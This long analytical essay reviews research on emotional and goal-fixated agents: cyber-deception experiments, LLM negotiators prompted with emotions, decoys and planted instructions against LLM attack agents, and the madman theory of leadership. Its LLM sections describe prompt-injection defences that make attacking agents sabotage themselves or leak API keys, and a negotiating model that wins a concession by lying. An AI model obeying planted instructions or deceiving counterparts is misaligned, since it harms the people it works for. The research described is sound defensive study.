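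A misled attacker may eventually realise what is happening. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (Yang and Zhu, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which the defender's advantage fades as the attacker learns, but she can restore it by switching to a new deception at the right moment. Good timing raised her total reward in the model by at least 40 per cent. The model's numbers draw on human experiments, but nobody has shown that real attackers would respond in the same way.

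### Anger, fear and motive

Most of these experiments study errors of judgement, which even a calm attacker with ordinary aims can make. Correcting an attacker who misjudges the odds of meeting a guard may fix that error, but an angry attacker might know the odds and strike anyway. The finding that people misread logs or persist with decoys is therefore only weak evidence about whether anger makes them exploitable.

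GAMBiT came closest to testing this. Its original plan was partly to overwhelm attackers' rational thinking with emotion and stress. Beltz and colleagues describe one attacker who interacted with more triggers towards the end of the second day, and they suggest that time pressure, frustration and fatigue may have made him more vulnerable. They acknowledge that he may not have come across the triggers earlier, and that more research is needed to confirm the idea.

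The data for a better test may already exist. In the second and third rounds of GAMBiT, the attackers answered hourly questions about their feelings, and Beltz and colleagues have released the data to other researchers. They could check whether people who became frustrated in one hour wasted more commands in the next. Failure can cause frustration as well as result from it, so a convincing experiment would have to frustrate some attackers deliberately and leave others alone.

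Yang and colleagues surveyed their students' moods and frustration and found that satisfaction of search notably changed the students' emotional states. This doesn't establish that students who were already angry or frustrated searched worse.

Fear was largely missing from GAMBiT. Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* that GAMBiT's attackers faced no real penalty for being caught. A criminal who might go to prison could be much more cautious with a suspicious password than a paid tester. He might also panic after an alarm and make mistakes that a tester wouldn't.

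The experiments also provide almost no evidence about motive. GAMBiT's attackers all had the same assigned objectives, and the people at the security events were competing for prizes. Hitaj and colleagues speculate that a political hacker might become more afraid of loss after finding evidence of a company's wrongdoing, but they didn't test this. None of these experiments compared people who wanted money with people who wanted revenge, such as employees who attack their own company because of a grievance.

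Motive could easily change which traps work. Suppose a dismissed clerk wants only to destroy his former manager's files. A fake list of bank passwords might delay a thief for hours, but it wouldn't interest the clerk. He would probably open a folder with the manager's name on it at once, and if the files inside were worthless, he might spend all night looking for the real ones. But the company would have to know about his grudge to choose that bait.

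## Experiments: language-model agents given emotions or fixed targets

Language models are the programs behind modern chatbots. Researchers can run two copies of the same model, tell one to be angry, and have both haggle over the same goods hundreds of times to see which is easier to exploit. This is close to comparing an angry person with an exact copy who isn't angry, which nobody can do.

The only difference between the two copies is a few lines of text in their instructions. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) say they don't assume the models feel anything. An "angry buyer" in these experiments is a model playing a role, so the results are about angry behaviour, not anger itself. But the role can affect the buyer's decisions as well as its tone, unlike the scripted anger in most of the experiments on human bargainers.

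### Buyers who refuse every deal

Luca and colleagues had five models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, bargain over 350 real products priced from $6 to $12.5 million. The buyer and seller were always copies of the same model. Each agent had one of five emotions or none, and the researchers ran every combination of emotions three times per product at two budgets, for a total of 378,000 negotiations.

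| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Average saving over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |

The last column is roughly the product of the other two, so a failed negotiation counts as zero savings. By that measure, happy buyers saved more than twice as much as buyers with no emotion, and angry buyers saved nothing.

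The deal rates look low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so the right decision was to refuse. In the other half, the buyer's budget was 20 per cent above the retail price. Even if every deal came from that half, angry buyers closed a deal in less than 1 per cent of those negotiations, while happy buyers did so in about 58 per cent.

Sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for buyers with no emotion, although the most expensive properties probably dominate this average. But the angry buyers rejected the seller's terms in 87 per cent of negotiations, and their talks lasted about six turns on average, compared with nearly 11 for buyers with no emotion.

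Angry sellers averaged 17.8 per cent above cost when they made a sale, compared with 12.8 per cent for sellers with no emotion. However, they sold only about half as often, so they earned about 1 per cent of cost per negotiation instead of 1.6. The buyer always had the final say in these negotiations, which limited the damage a seller's anger could do.

The wording of the instructions could have caused some of this. Angry agents were told to respond firmly and resist requests for discounts, which makes little sense for a buyer. But Luca and colleagues got similar results when they gave the models only the name of the emotion.

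The angry buyers lost money, but the sellers didn't exploit them, since the sellers also went without a sale. A rival who wanted the same house would have had more to gain from making the buyer angry.

A useful experiment would separate the angry words from the angry decisions. One copy of a model could write furious messages while a calm copy decided which offers to accept. If the sellers still lowered their prices, the calm copy could take the discount that the angry buyers failed to take.

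### Fixed emotions and chosen ones

Yunbo Long at Cambridge and colleagues have built several systems that choose which emotion a negotiator should express. Their results come from their own tests, so independent tests would be useful.

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these systems in 2,700 negotiations over 20 items such as furniture, used cars and rented rooms. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, and only the buyers had emotional instructions. Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted throughout often got better prices than buyers with no emotion, but negative emotions also made the talks more likely to break down.

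Anger did much better here than in Luca and colleagues' study. The instructions may explain the difference, because EvoEmo told both sides to be flexible and not to get stuck on small price differences. A buyer who is angry but keen to reach a deal can accept a concession when the seller offers one.

The most effective emotion also depended on which model was the seller. GPT-5-mini conceded to anger and disgust but not to sadness or fear, while DeepSeek-V3.1 responded more to sadness and fear. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly responded to any fixed emotion.

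EvoEmo's main method lets the buyer change its emotion from turn to turn. Each policy is a table of probabilities for moving between emotions, such as a 60 per cent chance that an angry turn leads to a sad one. The system starts with 20 random policies and scores each one by how much the buyer saves and how quickly. A failed negotiation scores zero. The system keeps the best policies, mixes and randomly alters the others, and repeats this for five generations. In one test, savings rose from 11.4 per cent after the first generation to 41.7 per cent after the fifth.

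The evolved buyers saved more than the fixed-emotion buyers against every seller, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost always reached a deal. But they had practised against the same sellers they faced in the test, while the fixed-emotion buyers had no practice. For a fairer comparison, the researchers could have spent the same effort finding the best single emotion to use against each seller.

In one transcript, a buyer with a target price of $108 for a $120 chandelier tearfully claims that it can afford only $60 and that paying $85 would mean skipping meals. The seller, which had no emotional instructions, sighs that this pains it and lowers its price to $100. The buyer then briefly writes both sides of the conversation, including an agreement on $96, but ends up paying $100. The seller seems to have conceded because it believed a false story, so the buyer's sadness worked largely as a lie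 about its budget.

*EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested single emotions more systematically. It gave a debt collector each of 28 emotional labels in turn and ran it 20 times on each of 20 cases. Several emotions scored significantly better than a neutral instruction. But another language model scored the collector's messages, so a high score might mean only that they sounded persuasive.

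They then compared three versions of a larger negotiator, Qwen3.5-Plus, on 20 new cases in each of four settings. One version had no emotion, one had a random emotion at every turn, and one used a program that had learned from earlier negotiations which emotion to choose. The percentages below measure how far the final terms favoured the negotiator, with a failed negotiation scored as zero.

| Setting | No emotion | Random emotion | Learned choice |
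|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting a debt | 5.0 | 40.6 | 63.6 |
| Disaster rescue | 15.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Scheduling surgery | 35.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| A student's bedtime | 45.9 | 43.8 | 47.9 |

In the debt cases, the collector did much better with randomly chosen emotions than with none. Learning which emotions to use helped further, but more than half of the total gain came from having emotions at all. One possible reason is that the collector with random emotions talked for longer, about 14 rounds instead of 8.5.

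In the surgery cases, learned choice reached an agreement every time but gained nothing. The negotiator with no emotion seems to have got everything it wanted in seven of the 20 cases, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The learning program had received a large fixed reward for any agreement, plus credit for winning concessions. It may have learned to settle quickly, since these talks lasted about three rounds instead of 4.5. The disaster results look equally bad for learned choice, but the difference there is only about three good outcomes against one.

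Long and colleagues also trained a smaller model to put the chosen emotions into words. The full system scored 72.2 in the debt cases, compared with 8.8 for the same small model without training. One trained version with no emotional instructions scored 55.0, so much of the improvement came from learning to bargain. In the disaster cases, the untrained model outscored the full system, 37.9 to 30.0.

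Another of their systems, *EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026), combines three programs that choose emotions. One uses a table of payoffs, one learns by trial and error, and one judges which emotion would be plausible. A coordinator gives more weight to whichever has been most reliable. With GPT-4o-mini as the negotiator, the combined system had better average outcomes than no emotional guidance in all four settings, but the margins of error overlapped every time. The gain was tiny in the debt cases (14.8, compared with 14.5) and largest in the bedtime cases (75.6, compared with 57.3).

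Choosing emotions by a single rule could be much worse than having none. In the surgery setting, GPT-4o-mini averaged 85.7 without guidance, 42.8 with the payoff table and 8.2 with trial and error. The margin of error on the 85.7 runs from 57.1 to 100, far too wide for the 100 cases the researchers report, so that average may come from fewer cases. Still, the drop to 8.2 is too large to be explained by a small sample.

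So changing emotions isn't an advantage in itself. Of EvoEmo, EmoDistill and EmoMAS, only EvoEmo directly compares the prices obtained with fixed and chosen emotions. The chosen emotions got better prices, after practice against the same opponents.

### Negotiators with no assigned emotion

These studies compare emotional models with unprompted ones, but an unprompted model isn't a purely instrumental agent. In Luca and colleagues' study, buyers given no emotion closed at most 31 per cent of the deals they could afford. A buyer who wanted the goods and cared only about price would have closed nearly all of them. An emotional model can therefore beat an unprompted one and still do worse than a purely instrumental agent would.

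EmoMAS tested how an unprompted model performs when its opponent uses emotional tactics. In the surgery setting, GPT-4o-mini reached agreement with an ordinary opponent in 86 per cent of cases. The rate fell to 20 per cent against an opponent that used deadlines and claims of scarcity, 58 per cent against one that played the victim, and 70 per cent against one that made threats. The full EmoMAS system kept its agreement rate at 50 per cent under pressure.

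The unprompted model's average outcome fell to 18.8, almost exactly in line with its agreement rate, so it seems to have got good terms whenever it reached a deal. Its outcome fell because talks collapsed, not because it gave in to the pressure, and the opponent lost the agreement too. In the bedtime setting, however, pressure raised agreement from 60 to 70 per cent.

Models given no emotional instructions also have habits that an opponent could exploit. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in several bargaining games. In one, a seller with a cost between 20 and 40 bargained with a buyer who valued the item at between 60 and 80. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played this game against copies of themselves, the final price closely followed the seller's opening offer. The rank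 correlation was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that a higher opening offer always led to a higher final price.

If a higher opening offer raises the final price, a seller can profit by asking for more at the start. For example, if an item costs the seller 30 and is worth 70 to the buyer, the seller might open at 62 instead of 50 and keep most of the extra 12. But a correlation between opening offers and final prices can't establish that one causes the other, because a seller that opens high may also bargain harder later. An experimenter would have to set the opening offers at random to separate the two effects.

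The sellers' opening offers were also predictable. Whatever the item had cost them, they tended to ask for 50 or another multiple of five. Ríos and colleagues suggest that opponents could exploit this habit, but it may also partly protect sellers. If sellers with costs of 22 and 38 both open at 50, a buyer can't tell from the offer how low either would go.

Some models bargained better than others. In a multi-round ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 when proposing to GPT-4.1 mini. In the buying and selling game, GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. A weak bargainer can lose a lot to a strong one even when neither is emotional.

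### Older and newer models

All of these negotiators are older than the leading models of autumn 2026. Some, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, were already old when tested. The newest include GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3.5-Plus.

Newer models may also hurt their own results as buyers when told to be angry, because all five models that Luca and colleagues tested did. Each closed a deal in less than 1 per cent of negotiations under that instruction. A more capable model would probably follow the instruction just as faithfully, though it might also sound angry and still accept a good price.

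I am more cautious about how opponents respond to emotion. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro belong to roughly the same generation, yet anger influenced one and barely affected the other. In the debt cases, EmoDistill's trained negotiator scored 68.9 against both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which it had not been trained against, but only 13.3 against a small Qwen model. An emotional strategy that works on today's models needs retesting on each new one.

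Better reasoning doesn't seem to remove the pull of the opening offer. Researchers had found this effect in an earlier generation of models, and Ríos and colleagues found it again in models that reason much better.

### Decoys for automated attackers

Language models can also break into computer systems with little human help. Someone gives the model a target, such as a secret file, and it works out the steps. Such an attacker looks goal-fixated, so defenders might hope to mislead it with a fake version of its target.

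Some defenders instead plant text that the attacker may mistake for an instruction. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces this idea to several groups that developed it in late 2024. One of them, Pasquini and colleagues, built Mantis, a system that hides instructions in decoy services. These instructions can make the attacker sabotage its own work or compromise the machine of the person who sent it.

Planted instructions work when an attacking agent is too weakly fixated on its target. A completely fixated agent would ignore text telling it to stop or to attack something else. Developers increasingly train models to resist planted text, so the early successes may be hard to repeat.

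Other defences rely on ordinary deception, such as fake files and passwords. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes CHeaT, a defence by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky that hides real assets, plants false ones and sets traps designed for language models. According to *Rouxii* (2026), a defence of this kind protected all 11 machines in a test, and most of its techniques needed no planted instructions. But the attackers in such tests had no special means of recognising deception.

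*Say Shibboleth* reports that an attacker correctly identified well-known types of decoy in 97 per cent of cases when it was told which clues to look for, and in 19 per cent when it wasn't. Its target was presumably just as important to it either way, so it was vulnerable mainly because it didn't know the clues. Custom-built decoys would probably be harder to spot, since their clues aren't public.

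Decoys also work less well when the real target is within reach. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested eight automated attackers on a website with one real weakness and a separate decoy that adapted its replies to the attacker's actions. The attackers broke into the real target in 95.8 per cent of runs without the decoy and 79.2 per cent with it.

In 18.8 per cent of runs, the decoy also got the attackers to reveal their own API keys, the passwords that let a program use a paid service. Anyone with such a key can run up bills in the attacker's name, so revealing it is a clear material loss to the attacker's owner. A purely instrumental attacker that understood the situation would have avoided this loss. But the attackers may have revealed their keys because they were mistaken about who was asking, rather than because they would accept any loss to reach their target.

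A defender can also let the attack appear to succeed. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that sends confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the real service, where their methods work as usual. An attacker might then report a planted secret as genuine and stop. Like the false password in GAMBiT, the planted secret would fool an attacker that cared only about money.

To test whether fixation itself makes an attacker easier to exploit, researchers would need to change the attacker's goal and keep its information the same. Suppose a file is worth $100 to the attacker's owner and each hour of searching costs $5 in computing. If the attacker thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of finding the file in the next hour, it has good reason to continue, even if a decoy has misled it about the odds. Suppose the researchers then convince it that the chance is only 2 per cent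 and won't improve. Another hour would cost $5 for an expected gain of $2, so an attacker told to make money should stop. If an attacker told to get the file at any cost keeps searching, the defender can keep costing its owner money without deceiving it further.

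## Historical record: leaders thought to be irrational

Political scientists can't experiment on a president's emotions, so they compare leaders whom other governments thought mad with leaders they thought sane, and look at which ones got their way. The stakes are much higher than in a laboratory, but the leaders also differ in many other ways.

### The madman theory

In 1959, the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave a lecture called "The Political Uses of Madness". As McManus explains in *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), Ellsberg imagined a "blackmailer" who demands something from another country and threatens war if it refuses. If war would be ruinous for both sides, nobody will believe a sane blackmailer's threat, so he does better if he is "convincingly mad". Ellsberg thought the blackmailer could be unpredictable, so that his opponent sees at least a 1 per cent chance that he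 will do anything. Or he could be perfectly predictable but have strange preferences, such as not minding the costs of war or accepting nothing short of total victory.

A 1 per cent chance of war is enough to make a country give in if it thinks war would be more than 100 times as bad as giving in. That could easily be true of a nuclear war over a minor demand, but probably not of a border skirmish.

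Schelling made a similar argument without separating the two forms. Ellsberg told McManus that he meant his version as a warning about how America's enemies might behave, but Richard Nixon wanted to use the idea himself. Nixon reportedly told his aide H. R. Haldeman that word of his obsession and temper would bring the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, to Paris within two days to beg for peace.

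In October 1969, Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces and flew nuclear-armed bombers. He hoped to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to compromise. North Vietnam did not compromise, and American forces stayed in the war until 1973. According to McManus, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded that Nixon never persuaded his opponents that he was mad enough to carry out a nuclear threat. His failure is therefore better evidence that madness is hard to fake than that being thought mad doesn't help a leader.

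### What happens to leaders with a reputation for madness

McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?* (2021) was the first test of the theory on a large number of leaders. She classified each leader's reputation for madness as strong, slight or absent by searching news reports for adjectives that implied the leader was mad, then looked at what happened to the leader in the following year. The study first appeared online in 2019, and McManus (2020) corrected an error in its measure of relative military strength. The figures below use her corrected estimates.

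McManus tested general deterrence, meaning whether other countries leave a leader alone, with 62,384 observations, each covering two leaders in one year. In about 0.7 per cent of them, one leader started a military dispute with the other by threatening, displaying or using force. She also tested what happened once a dispute had started. In about 42 per cent of 759 disputes, the target responded with military action of its own. If we start from these averages, her estimates imply the following.

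| Outcome | No reputation for madness | Slight reputation | Strong reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leader starts a dispute with him | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| His target fights back when he starts a dispute | 42% | 35% | 59% |

Opponents challenged leaders thought to be mad far more often than they challenged other leaders, although the theory predicts that they would be afraid to. This result held when McManus ignored quotations, used only news sources from outside the United States, or compared leaders within the same region.

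The evidence about disputes that had already begun is weaker. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes involved an initiator with a strong reputation for madness, and the effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five years instead of using the latest year. The difference between 42 and 35 per cent for a slight reputation could easily be due to chance.

However, a slight reputation seemed to help militarily weak leaders. If the initiator has a fifth of the two countries' combined military strength, the estimates imply that a slight reputation cuts the chance of resistance from 42 per cent to about 15 per cent. The benefit is statistically significant only when the initiator has less than about 40 per cent of the combined strength. The evidence that the benefit depends on military strength is also fairly weak, since it passes only a lenient test of significance.

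### Why an opponent might refuse to give in

McManus thinks a reputation for madness backfires because it makes a leader's threats more credible but his promises less so. A country gives in to a threat to avoid being attacked. If it expects the leader to attack anyway, or to come back with another demand, it gains little by giving in. It may even prefer to fight now, before its concessions have made him stronger. The same problem came up in the sharing game, where player 1 had no reason to share with someone who hated her enough to wreck the deal afterwards.

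Suppose a country would lose 10 by giving in and 100 in a war. It should give in only if that lowers the chance of war by more than 10 percentage points. A leader who is certain to attack after a refusal and 95 per cent likely to attack after a concession won't get the concession, because it lowers the chance of war by only 5 points, even though nobody doubts his threat.

If this is the explanation, a reputation for madness should hurt powerful leaders most, because they are the most dangerous to trust. McManus found this pattern in disputes that had already begun, but in general deterrence the reputation hurt weak leaders more. Other countries may have attacked weak leaders who seemed mad because it was safe to do so. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a summary of a talk McManus gave at a Chinese business school, describes later work using a survey and survey experiments. In it she again argues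 that perceived madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less so, especially when the reputation is very strong.

### Fixation, temper and general madness

Journalists who call a leader mad rarely say what kind of madness they mean. In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus distinguishes leaders who weigh consequences but have extreme preferences from leaders who sometimes don't weigh consequences at all, often because they are angry. She divides each group by whether the madness is limited to certain issues or provocations or affects everything the leader does, which gives four types.

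Of the four types of leader thought to be irrational, the one with extreme preferences about a single issue is close to a goal-fixated agent, and the one who loses his temper when challenged is close to an emotionally driven agent. The other two are a leader who always wants more and doesn't mind fighting for it, and one who might attack at any time because of a mood or a delusion.

The example with costs of 10 and 100 shows why the differences matter. The chances of war below are invented.

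| Leader's reputation | Chance of war if the target refuses | Chance of war if it gives in | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and calculating | 5% | 0% | 5 | 10 |
| Fixated on the issue in dispute | 100% | 0% | 100 | 10 |
| Loses his temper when defied | 30% | 0% | 30 | 10 |
| Always wants more | 100% | 95% | 100 | 105 |
| Erratic without provocation | 30% | 25% | 30 | 35 |

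The target gives in to the fixated leader and the one with a temper, but not to the others. The fixated leader has an advantage over the one with a temper if the target loses 40 by giving in, instead of 10. The target still gives in to the fixated leader, because it would lose 100 by refusing him. But it defies the leader with a temper, because a 30 per cent chance of war is an expected loss of only 30.

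McManus argues that a perceived fixation on one issue is helpful, a temper under provocation is potentially helpful, and both kinds of general madness are harmful. She illustrates each type with a case.

**Hitler in 1938.** The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, called Hitler "half mad" in early September 1938, but after meeting him told the cabinet that Hitler had shown no signs of insanity. British officials thought Hitler was calculating but cared so much about the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, that refusing him would certainly mean war. Hitler also assured Chamberlain that it was his last territorial ambition in Europe. Chamberlain may have exaggerated to his colleagues how much he believed this, but he and other officials at least hoped it was true. Britain and France let Hitler have the territory.

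A leader known to be weighing the likely losses from war would probably have found it harder to get the Sudetenland by threats. But Hitler's aims went beyond the Sudetenland. In March 1939, he occupied the rest of the Czech lands, and Britain went to war with Germany that September after he invaded Poland. The case is evidence that a leader can gain from being thought fixated on one issue, and that the benefit may end when the other side discovers that he wants more.

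**Khrushchev in 1958–1959.** Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened to end the Western powers' military access to West Berlin in six months. Western officials thought he strongly wanted to avoid war, but some feared he might start one in anger. The American secretary of state had described him in 1956 as "essentially emotional" and often drunk. The British ambassador in Moscow worried that firmness might provoke a wild reaction, and the British government was ready to make concessions. President Eisenhower thought backing down would damage America's position too much, so he accepted the risk of war. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959.

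The British and American responses fit the example in which a temper works only on a target that doesn't much mind giving in. However, the two governments also judged the danger differently. By 1959, some American officials suspected that Khrushchev's moods were an act, and defying him would take less courage if he was acting than if he had lost control.

British intelligence described Saddam Hussein as a rational calculator with an appetite for power and a distorted view of costs and benefits. Officials under George W. Bush believed that Saddam would always try to expand his power, which affected how they responded when he made concessions. He let weapons inspectors back into Iraq in late 2002, but the United States still invaded in 2003.

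Bill Clinton's administration had faced the same man and thought pressure could contain him. This is the most useful comparison in the four cases, because the leader stayed the same while his opponents' view of him changed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of that view, because the attacks of September 11, 2001 had also made Americans less willing to tolerate threats, and Bush's officials were more inclined to intervene abroad in general.

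**Qaddafi in 1986.** American officials thought the Libyan leader Muammar al-Qaddafi might lash out without provocation, and the CIA judged that nobody could control him. After the bombing of a Berlin disco, Ronald Reagan ordered airstrikes on Libya whose targets included the barracks where Qaddafi lived. The White House had prepared a statement in case he died, calling his death "a fortunate by-product" of self-defence. Qaddafi survived. In the early 2000s he gave up terrorism and his weapons of mass destruction, and relations with the United States improved. He may therefore have been easier to influence than Reagan's officials assumed.

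McManus presents these cases as a test of whether her theory is plausible, not as proof. She studied only one leader of each type and chose leaders who seemed to fit. Differences in military power could also explain much of the pattern. Hitler and Khrushchev led great powers that could do enormous damage in a war, while Saddam and Qaddafi led much weaker countries that the United States could attack at relatively little risk. Separating the two explanations would require a leader of a weak country who had a narrow fixation and a leader of a powerful one who seemed mad about everything.

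### Experiments and angry speeches

Surveys avoid this problem because researchers can describe the same country and dispute to every respondent and change only the leader. Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius?* and found that perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages over foreign opponents. It also did the leader significant harm at home, which could cancel out those advantages. He argues that earlier research had underestimated the benefits abroad.

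Disapproval at home could also weaken the threat. If voters or generals would stop a leader they considered mad, a foreign government has less reason to fear him. But Schwartz's results come from survey answers, so they don't establish how a real government would respond during a crisis.

Anger can help leaders who don't have a reputation for madness. *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises* (Yoon, 2024) analysed public speeches from crises between 1946 and 1996 and found that threats were more credible when leaders expressed more anger. In Yoon's experiments, people thought an angry leader was more willing to use force, partly because he seemed less concerned about losses from fighting. Yoon also found that a leader's anger made the public at home more concerned about their country's reputation, which could make a bluff harder to abandon.

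Yoon's findings don't necessarily contradict McManus's. When a leader is furious about one invasion, his opponent can see a specific reason for the anger and may expect it to end if the invasion does. McManus also mentions Seanon Wong's research on the Berlin crisis, which suggests that anger can influence bargaining when the leader is usually calm. If a leader shouts every week, others have less reason to think that today's threat is different. But leaders probably sound angrier about things they would fight over, so evidence from their speeches can't fully separate the effect of anger from the effect of caring more about the issue.

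### Asking a madman for a promise

Governments that doubt a leader will leave them alone may ask him to promise it in a treaty. In data using McManus's measure, leaders with a strong, but not a moderate, reputation for madness are more likely than others to sign nonaggression pacts, in which countries promise not to use force against each other. The pattern is weaker when the other country is far away or has more military allies, which fits the idea that governments sign because they are afraid.

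A leader who frightens his neighbours may also want a pact with them, to reassure them or stop them from uniting against him. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed one in August 1939, which kept the Soviet Union from joining Britain and France against Hitler. So a frightening reputation may bring a leader some cooperation, but he has to offer a promise in return, and his neighbours can't be sure he will keep it. Saudi Arabia signed a pact with Saddam Hussein in 1989, but cut ties with him and joined the coalition that fought him after he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

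### Trump's threats

Donald Trump has openly praised unpredictability. In 2019, he said that an approach others had called crazy had brought North Korea to negotiate. North Korea held talks with him but kept its nuclear weapons.

Latham (2026) writes in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* that Trump, in his second term, has imposed tariffs and then withdrawn them, and has treated military force in much the same way. Seitz and Talmadge (2025) argue in Lawfare that the madman approach failed in the past and is unlikely to win Trump better deals.

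McManus's argument about promises suggests one reason why frequent reversals could weaken a threat. Suppose a tariff would cost a country $10 billion, and the country could offer concessions worth $3 billion to avoid it. If refusing makes the tariff certain and conceding rules it out, the country saves $7 billion by conceding. But if the president changes his mind so often that the chance of a tariff is 60 per cent after a refusal and 40 per cent after a concession, conceding reduces the expected cost of the tariff by only $2 billion, and the country would do better to refuse.

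Some concessions to Trump may have depended on his threats, and a calmer president might not have got more. The United States is a huge market, and many countries would give something up to keep access to it whoever was president. To measure the effect of his unpredictability, researchers would need to know what the same governments would have offered a predictable president who threatened the same tariffs.

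### What the record can't settle

Leaders often get a reputation for madness by doing something alarming. Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990, which gave other governments both a reason to call him mad and a reason to attack him. McManus controlled for the number of disputes each leader had recently started, but a count doesn't capture how shocking those disputes were. When she looked only at pairs of countries that had had a dispute in the previous 15 years, the estimated effect of a strong reputation for madness on being challenged fell by about 40 per cent. The remaining effect was still clearly harmful, but some of the original effect probably came from long-running hostility.

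Successful threats can also be missing from the record. If a government privately gives up a disputed island because it fears its neighbour, there may be no military dispute to count. Suppose a feared leader makes ten demands. Seven countries quietly give in, and two of the other three fight back. A calm leader also makes ten, but only two countries quietly give in, and three of the other eight fight back. In the recorded disputes, the feared leader meets resistance 67 per cent of the time and the calm one 38 per cent. Yet if everyone who didn't fight back gave in, the feared leader got his way eight times and the calm one seven.

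McManus tried a statistical model that accounted for which leaders got into disputes, and a strong reputation still made resistance more likely. This makes it less likely that missing cases explain the whole result, but the model can't account for demands that neither side made public.

These studies also do not compare what a leader's country gained or lost overall with what it would have gained or lost under a purely instrumental leader. More frequent attacks are usually bad for a country, but a leader who has seized a valuable province may still gain more from it than is lost in a few skirmishes over it.

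They also study leaders who seemed mad, whether or not they were. LSE's *Trump’s foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, based on an early version of McManus's study, says that real madness is likely to cause strategic errors even if seeming mad has benefits. Nixon could call off his nuclear alert after a few weeks when it failed to win concessions, but a president who had really lost control of his temper might have kept the bombers in the air.

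## Historical record: revenge, provocation and sacred values in armed conflict

Nuclear deterrence seems to depend on someone like a president who would keep the bombers in the air out of rage, even though such a president would endanger everyone. In Kavka's example, a purely instrumental leader would gain nothing by retaliating after a nuclear attack, so an enemy who was sure of this could strike first without fear.

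### Revenge as a deterrent

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'*, argue that enemies can't be sure of this because everyone knows what it is like to want revenge. In their account, the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred attackers, but an avenger strikes back because he expects to enjoy it, not to deter anyone. He therefore doesn't consider whether it will do any good. They think revenge deters best when people want it for its own sake.

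This resembles Frank's account of anger, but what the avenger stands to lose may be different. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, most people wouldn't pay $5 to punish a grab. A leader whose country is in ruins may have much less to lose by retaliating, although she would be killing millions of people who had no say in the attack. No leader has faced that choice, so the theory is mainly about what enemies expect.

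Even a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war may be enough to deter an enemy, as with Ellsberg's blackmailer. A calm leader would therefore be almost as safe as a vengeful one, as long as her enemies couldn't rule out her losing her temper. The lack of nuclear war fits McDermott and colleagues' theory, but it would also fit a world where leaders are calm and their enemies slightly fear retaliation.

McDermott and colleagues accept that a government can copy revenge without feeling it, by adopting a policy of automatic, irreversible and disproportionate retaliation. Such a threat is less believable on an ally's behalf, because the government's own people have less reason to be angry. They think this partly explains why some states station token groups of advisers in allied countries. The advisers couldn't stop an invasion, but their deaths would make the public at home want revenge. By contrast,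 they say, the Syrian government crossed Barack Obama's "red line" on chemical weapons without consequences. A purely instrumental president might also have decided that enforcing the line wasn't worth a war.

Revenge can't deter an attacker whom nobody can find or one who doesn't mind dying, so against such enemies the desire for revenge only adds to the violence. McDermott and colleagues say that Fidel Castro, for example, would have launched a suicidal nuclear attack on the United States in 1962 if he had controlled the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

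A desire for revenge can also become so strong that it no longer deters others. McDermott and colleagues distinguish anger, which makes people want the other side to behave better, from hatred, which makes them want it to suffer. They cite an experiment by Halperin and others on the Arab-Israeli conflict, in which making people angry increased their support for compromise, while making them feel hatred reduced it. A country has little reason to placate a neighbour that will probably attack anyway, just as there is little reason to placate the hateful player in the sharing game.

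### Vengeful publics

In *War and Revenge*, Stein asked whether vengeful countries start more conflicts, rather than whether they suffer fewer attacks, as they should if a readiness for revenge deters attackers. She compared democracies, using how long each had kept the death penalty as a measure of how widely its people approved of revenge. Those that had kept it longer were significantly more likely to start conflicts. In a 2019 book, Stein argues that leaders with vengeful populations use carefully chosen rhetoric to turn the desire for revenge into support for war, which leaves them freer to use force.

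Whether a country keeps the death penalty is a rough measure of its vengefulness. The United States has kept it and has fought more wars than most democracies, but its military power and alliances could explain the wars. Comparing individuals avoids some of this problem, because people who share a government can still disagree about punishment. *An Eye for an Eye* (Liberman, 2006) used support for the death penalty to measure people's moral attitudes to punishment, and found evidence that these attitudes affected opinions about the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq.

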